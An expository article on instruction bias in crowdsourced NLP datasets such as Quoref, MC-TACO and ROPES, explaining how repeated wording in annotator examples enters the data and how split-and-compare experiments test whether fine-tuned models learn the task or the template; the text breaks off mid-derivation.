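# Training on patterned examples and testing without the pattern: has the model learned the task or the template?

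## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Quoref is a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 24,000 English questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) built it to test coreference resolution, which means working out who or what a phrase refers to. One paragraph introduces tzykanion, the Byzantine form of polo, and says two sentences later that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". The question asks for the Byzantine name of the game Basil excelled at, so a reader has to trace "it" back to "tzykanion".

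Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found in *Don't Blame the Annotator* that about 59% of Quoref questions open with "What is the name" or a close variant. The task doesn't require that opening, since a question about coreference can also begin with "who", "where" or "which". As a result, a model can do well on Quoref by being good at one kind of question.

In *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) considered three explanations for why the model RoBERTa-large scored 78 out of 100 on Quoref (people score about 93). The model may have learned coreference from Quoref's training questions, it may have learned it earlier from general text, or most of the questions may not need coreference.

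There is some evidence for that last explanation. Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and judged that 22 did not require coreference. Wu and colleagues trained a model on questions cut down to their question word, and it still answered about 23% of Quoref's development questions correctly, which is close to the hand count. More worryingly, a model trained on only the one sentence most similar to each question answered about half of the questions correctly, so any coreference those questions need is probably very local.

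Neither check looks at the repeated opening. To see why it might matter, it helps to know how it gets into the data.

### How a crowdsourced dataset is built

Crowdsourcing means paying people online to do small pieces of work, often through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. To build a dataset this way, its creators write instructions that usually describe the task and include a few sample items, here called instruction examples. The workers read the instructions and then write their own items.

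Quoref's instructions explain that several phrases in a paragraph can refer to the same thing. They give a sample paragraph about the Pyramid of Unas with five good questions, two of which begin with "What is the name of". A second paragraph, about Barack Obama, comes with questions to avoid. Twenty-one workers passed a two-stage selection and wrote the final dataset. They earned US$7 for every ten questions, which typically took 20 minutes. As they wrote, a language model tried to answer each question, and the workers could submit only the questions it got wrong.

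Dataset creators do try to prevent copying. For SQuAD, an earlier dataset of more than 100,000 reading questions, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked workers to use their own words and disabled copy-and-paste on the paragraph. Such measures keep workers from lifting phrases out of the paragraph but do little to stop them from reusing the structure of a sample question, which is tempting when they have about two minutes for each question.

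The small number of workers makes this worse. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, estimated that datasets of this kind have roughly one worker per 100 to 1,000 items. Quoref's 21 workers wrote more than 1,100 questions each on average, so a habit one worker took from the instructions could appear in many questions.

After collecting the items, the creators divide them into a training set, from which models learn, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. Many datasets also have a development set for checks along the way. The division is usually random. Rajpurkar and colleagues, for instance, put 80% of their Wikipedia articles in the training set and 10% in each of the other two.

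A random split helps detect a model that has merely memorized its training items, but it doesn't remove wording that runs through the whole collection. If 60% of a large pool of questions share an opening and the creators draw 1,000 test questions at random, they should expect about 600 with that opening, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15. About 60% of the remaining training questions would have it too. Splitting by article keeps a paragraph from appearing in both sets, but the people who wrote the questions for each set still read the same instructions, so the same wording can appear in both.

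In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes moved, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Testing only on pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this.

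In a crowdsourced dataset, the counterpart of those fixed positions is an instruction pattern, a short wording that recurs in the instruction examples. Quoref has "What is the name", and a dataset about the duration of events has "How long did". The most frequent pattern is the dominant pattern. Parmar and colleagues call the over-representation of such patterns in the data that workers write instruction bias.

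### Fine-tuning, F1 and shortcuts

The models in these experiments are pre-trained before the researchers fine-tune them. Aalto University's course page *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* explains that pre-training on very large amounts of text gives a model broad language capabilities, and that later training can adapt it to a particular task. In fine-tuning, which is one such form of later training, the researchers run the model on task examples with known answers and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that its outputs move closer to those answers. They choose the fine-tuning examples but usually don't control the pre-training text. A model may therefore handle a form of question that was missing from its fine-tuning data because many questions of that form appeared in its pre-training text.

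The score in most of these experiments is F1, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. The textbook chapter *Retrieval-based Models* gives the recipe: treat each answer as an unordered bag of words, compute F1 for every question, and average the results. Take the question of who was injured while playing tzykanion with a man called Tatikios:

- Correct answer: Emperor Alexios I Komnenos
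- Given answer: Emperor Basil I

Two words match, "Emperor" and "I". Precision is the share of the given answer's words that also occur in the correct answer, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the given answer contains, here 2/4. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Researchers usually multiply by 100, so the model scores 57 even though it named the wrong emperor. Exact match, a stricter score, would be zero. This is an extreme case, but an F1 of 80 does not mean that a model got 80% of the questions right. *NumNet* (2019) describes a variant of F1 for DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset, in which the score is zero when the correct answer is a number and the model gives a different one.

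A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the data at hand without doing the intended task, and that fails when the data change. Going by position in the star-and-moon pictures is an example. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts similarly, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, distinguish three lines of work, which define shortcuts by their failure on changed data, their non-causal link to the right answer, or their fragility under small, deliberate changes to the input. The first definition fits here because the test changes the data.

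One possible shortcut on Quoref is to answer with whichever person or thing the paragraph mentions first or most often. Dasigi and colleagues found that the right answer was the first or most frequent entity in the paragraph for 51% of the questions that their BERT model, an earlier language model, answered correctly, and for 12% of those it got wrong. They concluded that the model exploits this regularity to some extent, though questions with such answers may also be easier for a model that does resolve coreference.

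The opening "What is the name" could support a rule like that, because it limits the answer to a name, and a paragraph may contain only a handful of those. But it does not identify which name is correct, so the model needs something else to choose among them. Finding a pattern in the questions does not show that a model has learned a shortcut from it, which needs separate evidence.

### The test, and four possible causes of a gap

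The test goes as follows. Researchers identify the dominant pattern and use it to divide both the training set and the test set into a pattern-bearing part and a pattern-free part. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the pattern-bearing training questions alone (pattern-only training) and another copy on all the training questions (full training). Then they score each copy separately on the two parts of the test set and compare. With P for the pattern-bearing test questions and N for the pattern-free ones, the quantity of interest is

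gap = F1(P) − F1(N)

For example, after pattern-only training on Quoref, the smaller of Parmar and colleagues' two T5 models scored about 86 on P and 66 on N, a gap of 20 points.

A gap like this may mean that the model learned the template, but it doesn't prove it. The model might be using a shortcut, such as picking the most prominent name whenever a question opens with "What is the name". That would work often enough on those questions but fail on a question about where a king built his pyramid.

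But the model could also have learned real coreference resolution for questions about names, and failed on the others because its fine-tuning data never showed it how to answer with a place or a list of objects. This is narrow training, in which the training data leaves out part of the task. Failing on the missing part doesn't show that the model used a shortcut on the part it was trained on.

The pattern-free questions may also just be harder for any model, however it was trained. One sample question in Quoref's instructions has the answer "between the complexes of Sekhemket and Djoser, in North Saqqara", and a model can lose F1 points on that in many more ways than on a one-word answer like "Unas".

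Some gaps are due to chance. ROPES, one of the datasets Parmar and colleagues used in their experiment, has only 42 test questions that contain the pattern, so a single answer can change the score on those questions by more than two points. Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so repeating it can produce a somewhat different model.

Several of these causes can be at work at once, and the size of the gap does not tell them apart.

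### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to work on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, workers were given a first sentence and wrote three second sentences, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. It labeled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Workers had often written contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", which the classifier could use to predict the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) similarly reports that some single "give-away" words occur so much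 more often with one label than with the others that a model can predict the label without the first sentence.

Gururangan and colleagues then ran a test similar to the one described above. The main difference is that they sorted the test items by whether their classifier had got them right, rather than by a wording that anyone can look up. They called the items it got right "easy" and those it got wrong "hard", and scored three full models, which saw both sentences, on each group. The best model scored 93% on SNLI's easy items and 73% on the hard ones.

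They also thought the sample item in SNLI's guidelines had "likely primed the annotators", but they did not pursue this further. The sample gives "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence implied by a description of two dogs running through a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of implied sentences in the finished dataset.

A year later, Geva and colleagues studied individual workers and found that, in some datasets, models did worse on items by people whose writing was missing from the training set. They recommended that different workers write the training and test sets. That would address personal habits but not instruction bias, because both groups would have read the same examples. In 2022, Parmar and colleagues studied the instructions themselves, looking for patterns in 14 datasets and running the split-and-compare test on seven. They published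 the final version at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in May 2023.

Language models now write some datasets in place of crowdworkers, and these datasets still contain give-away words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained only on the second sentences of the human-written SNLI correctly guessed 72% of the labels in SNLI's own evaluation set and 88% in one written by GPT-4. Some dataset creators run the 2018 check before releasing their data. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two 27-billion-parameter models given only the second sentences scored between 21 and 29 F1, below the 33 that its creators give for random guessing. The check is strictest when the model has first trained on the dataset's own sentences, as the 2018 classifier had.

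## Finding the pattern in the instructions and tracing it into the data

To find a pattern for splitting the data, Parmar and colleagues read each dataset's instruction examples and noted any sequence of two or more words that came up repeatedly. They merged sequences that meant nearly the same thing or shared many of their words, and kept the most frequent result as the dominant pattern. Then they searched the training and test sets for it with simple string matching, allowing for synonyms in some cases.

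MC-TACO is a convenient dataset to try this on because its lists of instruction examples are so short. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, introduced it as a test of common sense about time. Crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote a question about it that a reader could not answer by copying a phrase from the sentence. For questions about duration, the instructions contain three examples:

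- How long did Jack play basketball?
- How long did he do his homework?
- How long did it take for him to get the Visa?

All three begin with "How long did". Because "How long was" and "How long does" also ask for a duration, Parmar and colleagues widened the pattern to "How long AUX", where AUX is any of 20 auxiliary verbs, such as "is", "did", "would" and "must". This pattern matches 87.6% of the duration questions in MC-TACO's test set.

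The homework question is an example of what *not* to write, because the sentence that goes with it, "He spent two hours on his homework", already contains the answer. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the instructions from the dataset's creators and reprinted this part in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. There is nothing wrong with the question's wording, though, and a worker who followed the warning would still have read "How long did" one more time.

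Parmar and colleagues got their instructions from Mishra and colleagues, who had fixed errors, cut repetitions and, where they could, added negative examples to tasks with fewer than two. Parmar and colleagues don't specify whether they counted examples in the original or the edited versions, so their totals may include a few examples that crowdworkers never saw.

### The pattern in 14 datasets

Parmar and colleagues repeated the search for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. The table gives nine of the results. The counts of instruction examples are calculated from the percentages and totals they report.

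| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples with it | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration questions) | How long AUX | 3 of 3 (100%) | none | 87.6% |
| ClariQ (clarifying questions) | Are / Would / Do you | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 85.1% | 89% |
| DuoRC (movie plots) | How old / How / What / Who AUX | 7 of 10 (70%) | 85.1% | 84% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | How many field goals / years / yards / points / touchdowns | 7 of 10 (70%) | 62.5% | 62.5% |
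| CosmosQA (common sense) | What AUX | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| Quoref (coreference) | What AUX the (full / real / first / last) name | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 57% | 60% |
| ROPES (cause and effect) | Which AUX | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| HybridQA (tables and text) | Which AUX | 5 of 17 (29.4%) | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| MultiRC (multi-sentence reading) | What AUX | 1 of 7 (14.3%) | 38.4% | 41.5% |

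The paper reports that the dominant pattern covers an average of 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected items. In 10 of the 14 datasets, the pattern covers more than half of the instruction examples.

The 72.7% average slightly overstates the support for the hypothesis. MC-TACO has five kinds of question, each with its own instructions, and the average counts it five times, at 100% each time. Four of those five sets of instructions contain only two examples, and a pattern has to occur in both to count as repeated, so any pattern found there would score 100%. Counting MC-TACO once lowers the average to about 65% for the instruction examples, and from 62% to about 56% for the test sets. Both averages are still high, and the individual rows don't change.

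The percentages also depend on how much the patterns were merged. DROP's pattern is narrow, covering only questions that ask "how many" of one of five particular things. DuoRC's covers nearly every question that starts with "how", "what" or "who" followed by an auxiliary verb, so 85% there is much less surprising than 62.5% in DROP.

Parmar and colleagues think their figures underestimate instruction bias because they counted only one pattern per dataset, favored short patterns, and ignored looser paraphrases and subtler habits of style. These limitations are real, but there is also an error in the other direction, because the count includes every question that would have begun that way without any instructions.

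In five datasets (ClariQ, DuoRC, MultiRC, Quoref and ROPES), the pattern is more common in the collected data than in the instruction examples, although for ROPES this holds only in the training set. Parmar and colleagues note that these datasets had relatively many instruction examples, and infer that adding examples does not necessarily reduce copying, so a worker who reads 18 examples may copy as much as one who reads three. This is plausible, but the comparison is partly an arithmetic artifact, because a pattern that appears in every example on a short list cannot be more common in the collected data.

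In ROPES, the pattern appears in 74% of the training questions but only 21% of the test questions. If both sets came from the same instructions, something else must have differed between them.

### Instructions, task or ordinary English?

So far this is only a correlation. Perhaps MC-TACO's workers wrote "How long" because that is how English speakers ask about duration.

Parmar and colleagues consider this highly unlikely. One of their two reasons is that other wordings exist, such as "What is the duration of" and "For how much time", but people don't use these very often. The instructions also define event duration as the understanding of "how long events typically last", so the phrase reached the workers through the definition as well as the examples, and deleting the examples would not have removed it.

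Their other reason is that datasets with similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each resembling the instructions for its dataset. They compare QASC and HotpotQA, whose questions both require combining several facts. "What is" opens 48% of QASC's questions and 57% of its instruction examples, and they call this "entirely different" from HotpotQA's dominant pattern. I don't think this contrast is right as stated, because HotpotQA's pattern is "Which" or "What" plus an auxiliary verb, with an optional "In", "Of" or "From" in front, so every question that begins "What is" fits it. One of the HotpotQA questions they list as an illustration begins "What is the name of the third album".

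MultiRC is the weakest case. Its "What AUX" pattern appears in only one of the seven instruction examples (14.3%), so it doesn't meet the procedure's requirement that a pattern repeat. Around 40% of MultiRC's questions contain the pattern, but it's hard to believe that one example caused this when "what" is such a common way to start a question.

MultiRC looks ordinary in how often its questions begin with "what". Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, surveyed 60 datasets and tabulated the first words of their questions. "What" begins 36.6% of questions in MultiRC and 35.6% in MS MARCO, whose questions come from people using a search engine. In *CCQA* (2021), a large collection of questions taken from the web, "what" makes up 36.2% of the question words.

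But the standard is loose. Natural Questions, another dataset based on search queries, has only 15.5%, and MultiRC would look heavily biased by comparison. DREAM, which takes its questions from English exams written by experts, has 56.3%. The figure also depends on how the questions are counted. Dzendzik and colleagues give 43.4% for SQuAD, while *TyDi QA* (2020) gives 51% for SQuAD's development questions.

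A comparison rate that could settle the matter would have to come from people doing the same task with the same passages, under the same instructions minus the examples. The same string search would then run over both sets of questions:

excess = share with the pattern when writers see the examples − share when they don't

If MultiRC's workers had written "What AUX" in 40% of their questions without seeing any examples, the excess would be zero and the pattern would just reflect how people normally phrase questions in English. If they had done so in 15%, the examples would account for 25 percentage points. Nobody seems to have collected questions written without examples for MultiRC. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their limitations section, where they say they knew of no dataset of naturally occurring complex questions to compare with.

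The opening "What is the name" appears in 57–60% of Quoref questions. Of the more than 40 datasets for which Dzendzik and colleagues tabulate first words, only QASC (61.8%) has a higher share of questions that start with "what" at all. The task also doesn't require the longer opening, so ordinary English is a poor explanation for how common it is in Quoref.

DROP is harder to judge. Questions beginning "how many", "how much" or "how old" make up 60.4% of it, against 20% in the next highest dataset, but DROP is meant to test numerical reasoning, and "how many" is the obvious way to ask for a number. Some of its passages also describe football games, and anyone writing numerical questions about those will probably mention field goals and touchdowns. A fair comparison would need numerical questions that other people wrote about the same passages.

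### Experiments that varied the wording

Parmar and colleagues ran a small version of the comparison for two datasets. They asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions per task, using versions of MC-TACO's duration instructions and Quoref's instructions with and without the examples.

| Pattern | Without examples | With examples | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long" (MC-TACO) | 38% | 68% | 30 points |
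| "What is the name" (Quoref) | 8% | 32% | 24 points |

The questions also became less varied. When shown examples, the students used 4 different patterns instead of 10 for MC-TACO, and 5 instead of 9 for Quoref.

This is the most direct evidence that instruction examples put the pattern into the data, but the study is very small. The percentages fit 50 questions in each condition (19 against 34 for "How long"), so the same ten students probably wrote under both conditions. If so, the order of the conditions matters, because a student who had already seen the examples might well remember them, but Parmar and colleagues don't report it.

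The 30-point difference could also be due to chance, because a student who writes one "How long" question will tend to write another. If the 50 questions were independent, the standard error would be about 10 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If each student opened all five questions in the same way, there would be only ten independent observations per condition, the standard error would be about 21 points, and a 30-point difference would be unremarkable. The true standard error is presumably between these two. Chance is a less likely explanation because both tasks gave the same result.

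With examples, the students used "What is the name" in 32% of their questions, about half the rate in Quoref. This may be because they wrote only five questions each, while Quoref's workers wrote far more and had a strong incentive to settle into a routine. The students may also have known about dataset bias and avoided obvious copying. Either way, the 24-point excess is not a good estimate of how much the examples contributed to the real dataset. For MC-TACO, the 38% without examples probably isn't a natural rate if the students still read the definition, which contains "how long".

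Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, had already run a larger experiment, with actual crowdworkers. The workers did a different task, rewriting sentences in other words. Each worker took part only once and found out which version of the task they had only after accepting it. The researchers collected 200 paraphrases per version and judged by hand whether each kept the original meaning. They measured diversity with a score called PINC, which is higher when a paraphrase shares fewer word sequences with the original.

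| Examples shown to workers | Diversity (PINC) | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 84% |
| Two that changed only individual words | 55 | 90% |
| One that changed words, one that changed sentence structure | 58 | 89% |
| Two that each changed both | 68 | 74% |

Workers who saw examples that stayed close to the original sentence wrote paraphrases that did too. Those who saw examples with larger changes departed further from the original, but also got the meaning wrong more often. The kind of example therefore strongly affected what crowdworkers wrote. However, PINC compares a paraphrase with its source sentence, so it doesn't measure the related question of instruction bias, which is whether different workers' items resemble each other.

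The wording of instructions can also affect the language of people who never read them. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied CCPE-M, a set of conversations about movie preferences in which one person, the user, talks to another who plays a digital assistant (a Wizard-of-Oz setup). Only the people playing assistants had read the guidelines, which contain 324 words. Twenty of those words are forms of "like", and more than half of the sentences contain one. The assistants used "like" in their first turn in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of the users used it in their reply.

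"Like" is an ordinary word to use about movies, and Hansen and Søgaard don't report how often users said it when the assistant had not, but they do provide a rough comparison. In 211 sentences they gathered from Reddit discussions about movies, the verb "like" occurred in 15, or about 7%. In their CCPE-M test set, they counted 219 uses in 1,033 user sentences, or about 21 per 100. Part of that difference may come from the titles of the Reddit threads, which used words such as "favorite" and "love", and from Reddit users writing while CCPE-M's users spoke.

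Hansen and Søgaard also tested the effect of a single word. They asked some crowdworkers to imagine that someone wants to know what movies they "like", and that they "like" a particular one, such as Harry Potter. Others got the same scenario with "love" or "prefer". In the 120 responses, 40 for each verb, people were much more likely to use a verb if it had appeared in their version. This shows that people reuse wording they have just read. But the scenario contains almost the whole sentence they need, so the effect of a long set of guidelines could be a good deal weaker.

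A dataset called Taskmaster-1 gives a view of the same problem at the level of whole conversations. Its creators used two sets of guidelines for conversations about booking movie tickets. One lists the movie, then the city, then the theater; the other lists them in reverse. Hansen and Søgaard checked the order in which people actually mentioned them, in about 900 conversations:

| What people mentioned first | Guidelines start with the movie | Guidelines start with the theater |
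|---|---|---|
| Movie before city | 75% | 57% |
| City before theater | 90% | 92% |
| Movie before theater | 88% | 86% |

The guidelines shifted the order of movie and city by 18 points but hardly affected the theater, which usually came last even when the guidelines put it first. Presumably it is more natural to choose a movie and a city before a theater. If the dataset had used only the movie-first guidelines, the conversations would have followed their order most of the time, and one could have wrongly attributed all of that agreement to the guidelines. One could make the same mistake with MultiRC's "What".

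### Advice for writing instructions

Parmar and colleagues recommend making the instructions more diverse. Dataset creators could include many examples, use a language model to rephrase them, or regularly draw new ones from the items already collected. Adding more examples is unlikely to be enough on its own. WinoGrande, a common-sense dataset, had 19 instruction examples, more than any of the other datasets, but 14 of them shared a pattern that also appeared in 63% of the collected items. For MC-TACO's duration questions, three examples such as "How long did the game last?", "Did the game take more than an hour?" and "How many days did he wait for the visa?" would give workers less of a template than three that begin with "How long did".

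Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that leaving the examples out isn't obviously better. Their workers' paraphrases were somewhat more diverse with bold examples than with none, though the difference was not statistically significant. The bold examples also led to more mistakes, so a project that uses them should probably have other workers check the results.

For the rotating pool, the creators keep a growing collection of varied items and show each worker a different random sample. It's important to choose these items for variety. If the creators drew three examples at random from MC-TACO's finished duration questions, all three would have the "How long" pattern about 67% of the time (0.876³), and the examples would pass the bias on to the next worker.

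*Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) describes three methods from earlier work for getting more varied paraphrases from crowdworkers: showing them the most unusual items so far as hints, forbidding words that have become too typical, and using unusual items as the starting point for new ones. It reports that all three made the paraphrases more diverse and improved the models trained on them. Jiang and colleagues tried a method close to the third and got a PINC of 74, their highest, although only 68% of the paraphrases kept the right meaning. Paying workers an extra five cents for a paraphrase that nobody else had written made almost no difference.

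Parmar and colleagues also recommend analyzing word patterns during data collection and comparing them with those in the instruction examples. A simple way to do this would be to count the most common openings after every few hundred items. *Crowdsourcing Diverse Paraphrases for Training Task-oriented Bots* (2021) proposes using such counts to find the rarest sentence patterns, then showing workers examples of them and asking for more. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that a simple model could flag items that rely on overused strategies.

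Catching the problem early matters because it is hard to fix later. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting items that were too easy for a classifier, but saw that this can create new give-away words. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves "no" mostly in the other two categories, and a model can learn that pattern instead.

For *LINGO*, Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked five language-processing practitioners about bias detection, and all five said it mostly happens after the data exist. The team built a visual tool that lets instruction writers compare a set of instructions with similar ones, spot repeated wording and revise it. In a user study, both novices and experts wrote more varied instructions with the tool. However, the team tried the revised instructions on a language model, so their effect on what crowdworkers write is still unknown.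 A cheap pilot in which some workers see the examples and others don't could measure this effect for a particular dataset, and would also supply the comparison rate that MultiRC lacks.

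## Splitting the data and choosing the training sets

Once researchers have a pattern, they need a rule that sorts every item into P, the part with the pattern, or N, the part without it. The pattern alone leaves several decisions open. For ROPES, the pattern is "Which AUX", and Parmar and colleagues give "Which hair spray brand should Greg buy to be environmentally friendly?" as one of three examples. In all three, at least one word separates "which" from the auxiliary verb, so a program that looked for the two side by side would put all three in N.

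For Quoref, a full rule might put a question in P if, ignoring case, it contains "what", then one of the 20 auxiliary verbs, then "the", then optionally "full", "real", "first" or "last", then "name". This rule matches "What was the name of the house where Appleton Water Tower was built?", which a search for "What is the name" would miss.

The rule for identifying a pattern also has to specify where in the question the pattern can appear. One DROP question reads "After Akers 32-yard field goal, how many points behind was Washington?", so the DROP rule has to cover the whole question, not just its opening. Covering the whole question causes errors on ClariQ, where the rule matches any question containing "are you", "would you" or "do you". It correctly matches "Are you looking for a specific web site?", which a user can answer with yes or no. But it also matches "What kind of train are you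 looking for?", which can't be answered that way, though Parmar and colleagues list it as an example of the pattern. Requiring the pattern at the start of the question would fix the ClariQ errors but misclassify the DROP question.

N is also not free of all patterned wording. The Quoref rule puts questions that begin "What is the title of" in N, although they ask for much the same thing as questions that begin "What is the name of". Because Parmar and colleagues looked for only the dominant pattern in each dataset, N can also contain other wording from the same instructions. Seven of Quoref's 11 instruction examples lack the dominant pattern, and workers could have copied those too. Researchers can put close paraphrases in a third group, leave that group out of training and score it separately. Other patterns are harder to remove, so in practice "pattern-free" means free of only the dominant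 pattern.

### Checking the rule by hand

The check starts with a one-sentence definition of what belongs in P, such as "yes-or-no questions that begin with 'Are you', 'Would you' or 'Do you'". Someone then labels a random sample from each part without knowing which part each item came from. Suppose 190 of 200 sampled P items really belong in P, a share of a = 0.95, and 170 of 200 sampled N items really belong in N, a share of b = 0.85. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, an epidemiology paper, gives the variance of such a share as a(1 − a) divided by the number of items checked, so the standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points for a and 2.5 for b.

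Misfiled test items blend the two scores. If a model averages p on questions that truly have the pattern and q on those that don't, then

score on P as filed = a·p + (1 − a)·q

score on N as filed = b·q + (1 − b)·p

and subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (p − q)

With the shares above, the factor is 0.80, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 16. Dividing the measured gap by 0.80 gives the true gap.

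This correction works only if the misfiled questions are about as difficult as the others of their kind. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain that random sorting errors shrink a simple difference, while systematic errors can push a result in any direction. Their example is Perspective, a program that labels online comments as toxic or not. It is right 92% of the time but too often labels comments as toxic when they mention the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less likely to be toxic when the analysis used Perspective's labels, but this relationship disappeared with human labels.

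Something similar could happen here. If the DROP rule looked only at the start of each question, it would put the one about Akers in N. If such questions are harder than the rest of N, they would lower the score on N and make the gap look larger than it is. Reporting that the rule is 95% accurate wouldn't reveal this. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using the hand labels to correct the result. They say their argument extends to sorting by word lists, which is close to what a pattern rule does. The simplest version is to compute the gap on the hand-labeled items alone and compare it with the gap on all items. For a test set as small as the 203 ROPES items, a person can label every item.

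### How large the parts are

Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven datasets, including two not yet mentioned. PIQA has questions about how to do everyday physical tasks (pattern "How do" or "How can"), and SciQA has science questions (pattern "What AUX").

| Dataset | Training, P | Training, N | Test, P | Test, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | 7,286 | 1,280 | 4,006 | 493 |
| DROP | 48,422 | 28,987 | 5,960 | 3,576 |
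| MultiRC | 1,972 | 3,159 | 395 | 558 |
| PIQA | 7,508 | 9,663 | 1,401 | 1,867 |
| Quoref | 11,052 | 8,347 | 1,451 | 967 |
| ROPES | 1,046 | 366 | 42 | 161 |
| SciQA | 9,765 | 1,914 | 845 | 155 |

Splitting a large dataset can still leave one part small. SciQA has 1,000 test items, but only 155 are pattern-free. Scores run from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 50, and the standard error of an average over 155 items is at most 50/√155, or about 4 points. The limit is 7.7 points for the 42 pattern-bearing ROPES items and 1.3 points for Quoref's 1,451. This calculation is worth doing before training anything, because no choice of training set will make up for a test part that is too small.

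A second problem with ROPES is that 74.1% of its training items have the pattern, but only 20.7% of its test items do. The likely reason is that different people wrote the two sets. *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that seven workers wrote the training questions and two others wrote the development questions. Parmar and colleagues appear to have used the development questions as their test set. With only two writers, the share of "which" questions depends heavily on their habits.

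Parmar and colleagues' dataset sizes also look odd. ROPES has several questions about each short story, or situation. Lin and colleagues count 10,924 training questions about 1,411 situations, and 1,688 development questions about 203. Parmar and colleagues' totals of 1,412 and 203 match the numbers of situations almost exactly, so they may have used only one question for each. If the pattern's share stayed the same, all 1,688 development questions would include about 350 with the pattern instead of 42. Many would share a situation, so they would provide less information than 350 unrelated questions.

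Switching to the official ROPES test set would not be a good solution. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs*, found that the answer is a noun phrase for 84% of training questions and 85% of development questions, but for only 47% of official test questions. A model could do badly on the official test set because the answers are unfamiliar, however the questions are worded.

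### The training sets and what to compute from them

F(A, B) is the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. The score is usually F1, but Liu and colleagues use exact match on ROPES because F1 gives partial credit for answering "Village A" when the right answer is "Village B".

There are three basic choices for A: the pattern-bearing training examples (P), the pattern-free ones (N), or all of them (P and N). The gap after training on A is

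G(A) = F(A, P) − F(A, N)

G(P) is the gap after pattern-only training. As before, it mixes the effect of the training data with any difference in difficulty between the two test parts. One way around this is to keep the test questions the same and change only the training data:

benefit of adding pattern-free data = F(P and N, N) − F(P, N)

Both scores come from the same pattern-free questions, so the difficulty of those questions affects both. A large benefit means the model could learn to answer many of these questions once it had seen similar ones. It doesn't show what the model was doing before that, and some of the benefit may come from having more data.

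Researchers can train on graded mixtures to see how scores change with the share of pattern-free examples. They can start with all of P and gradually add pattern-free examples, or start with all of N and gradually add pattern-bearing ones. Starting with P is more useful for finding out how much pattern-free data a model needs.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, did this for four datasets. They sorted items with a model instead of a wording rule, grouping similar items and separating out those whose label was unusual for their group. Then they trained RoBERTa-large on the typical items alone and gradually put the unusual ones back. Restoring 20% of the unusual items closed about half the gap on unusual test items between the model trained only on typical items and one trained on everything. Further additions helped much less.

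Their result also shows why the sorting rule needs to be accurate on the training data. In MultiNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, the unusual items were 21% of the training set, so a fifth of them made up about 5% of what the model then trained on. If Quoref behaved the same way, a "pattern-only" training set with 5% misfiled questions could hide half of the effect the researchers were looking for.

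### Removing a constant difference in difficulty

A fourth quantity, the difference between gaps, uses pattern-free training as a comparison:

G(P) − G(N)

As an invented example, suppose any model scores 10 points lower on pattern-free questions, and training on questions of the same kind as the test questions raises its score by 6 points.

| Training set (invented scores) | Tested on P | Tested on N | Gap |
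|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| N | 74 | 70 | 4 |

The first gap is 10 + 6 = 16 and the second is 10 − 6 = 4. Subtracting the second from the first gives 12, and the 10 points of difficulty cancel out. If the kind of training question made no difference, both gaps would be 10 and the result would be zero. But a researcher who ran only pattern-only training would still see a 10-point gap.

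The result is 12 and not 6 because it counts the effect once on each test part. Rearranging the terms makes this visible:

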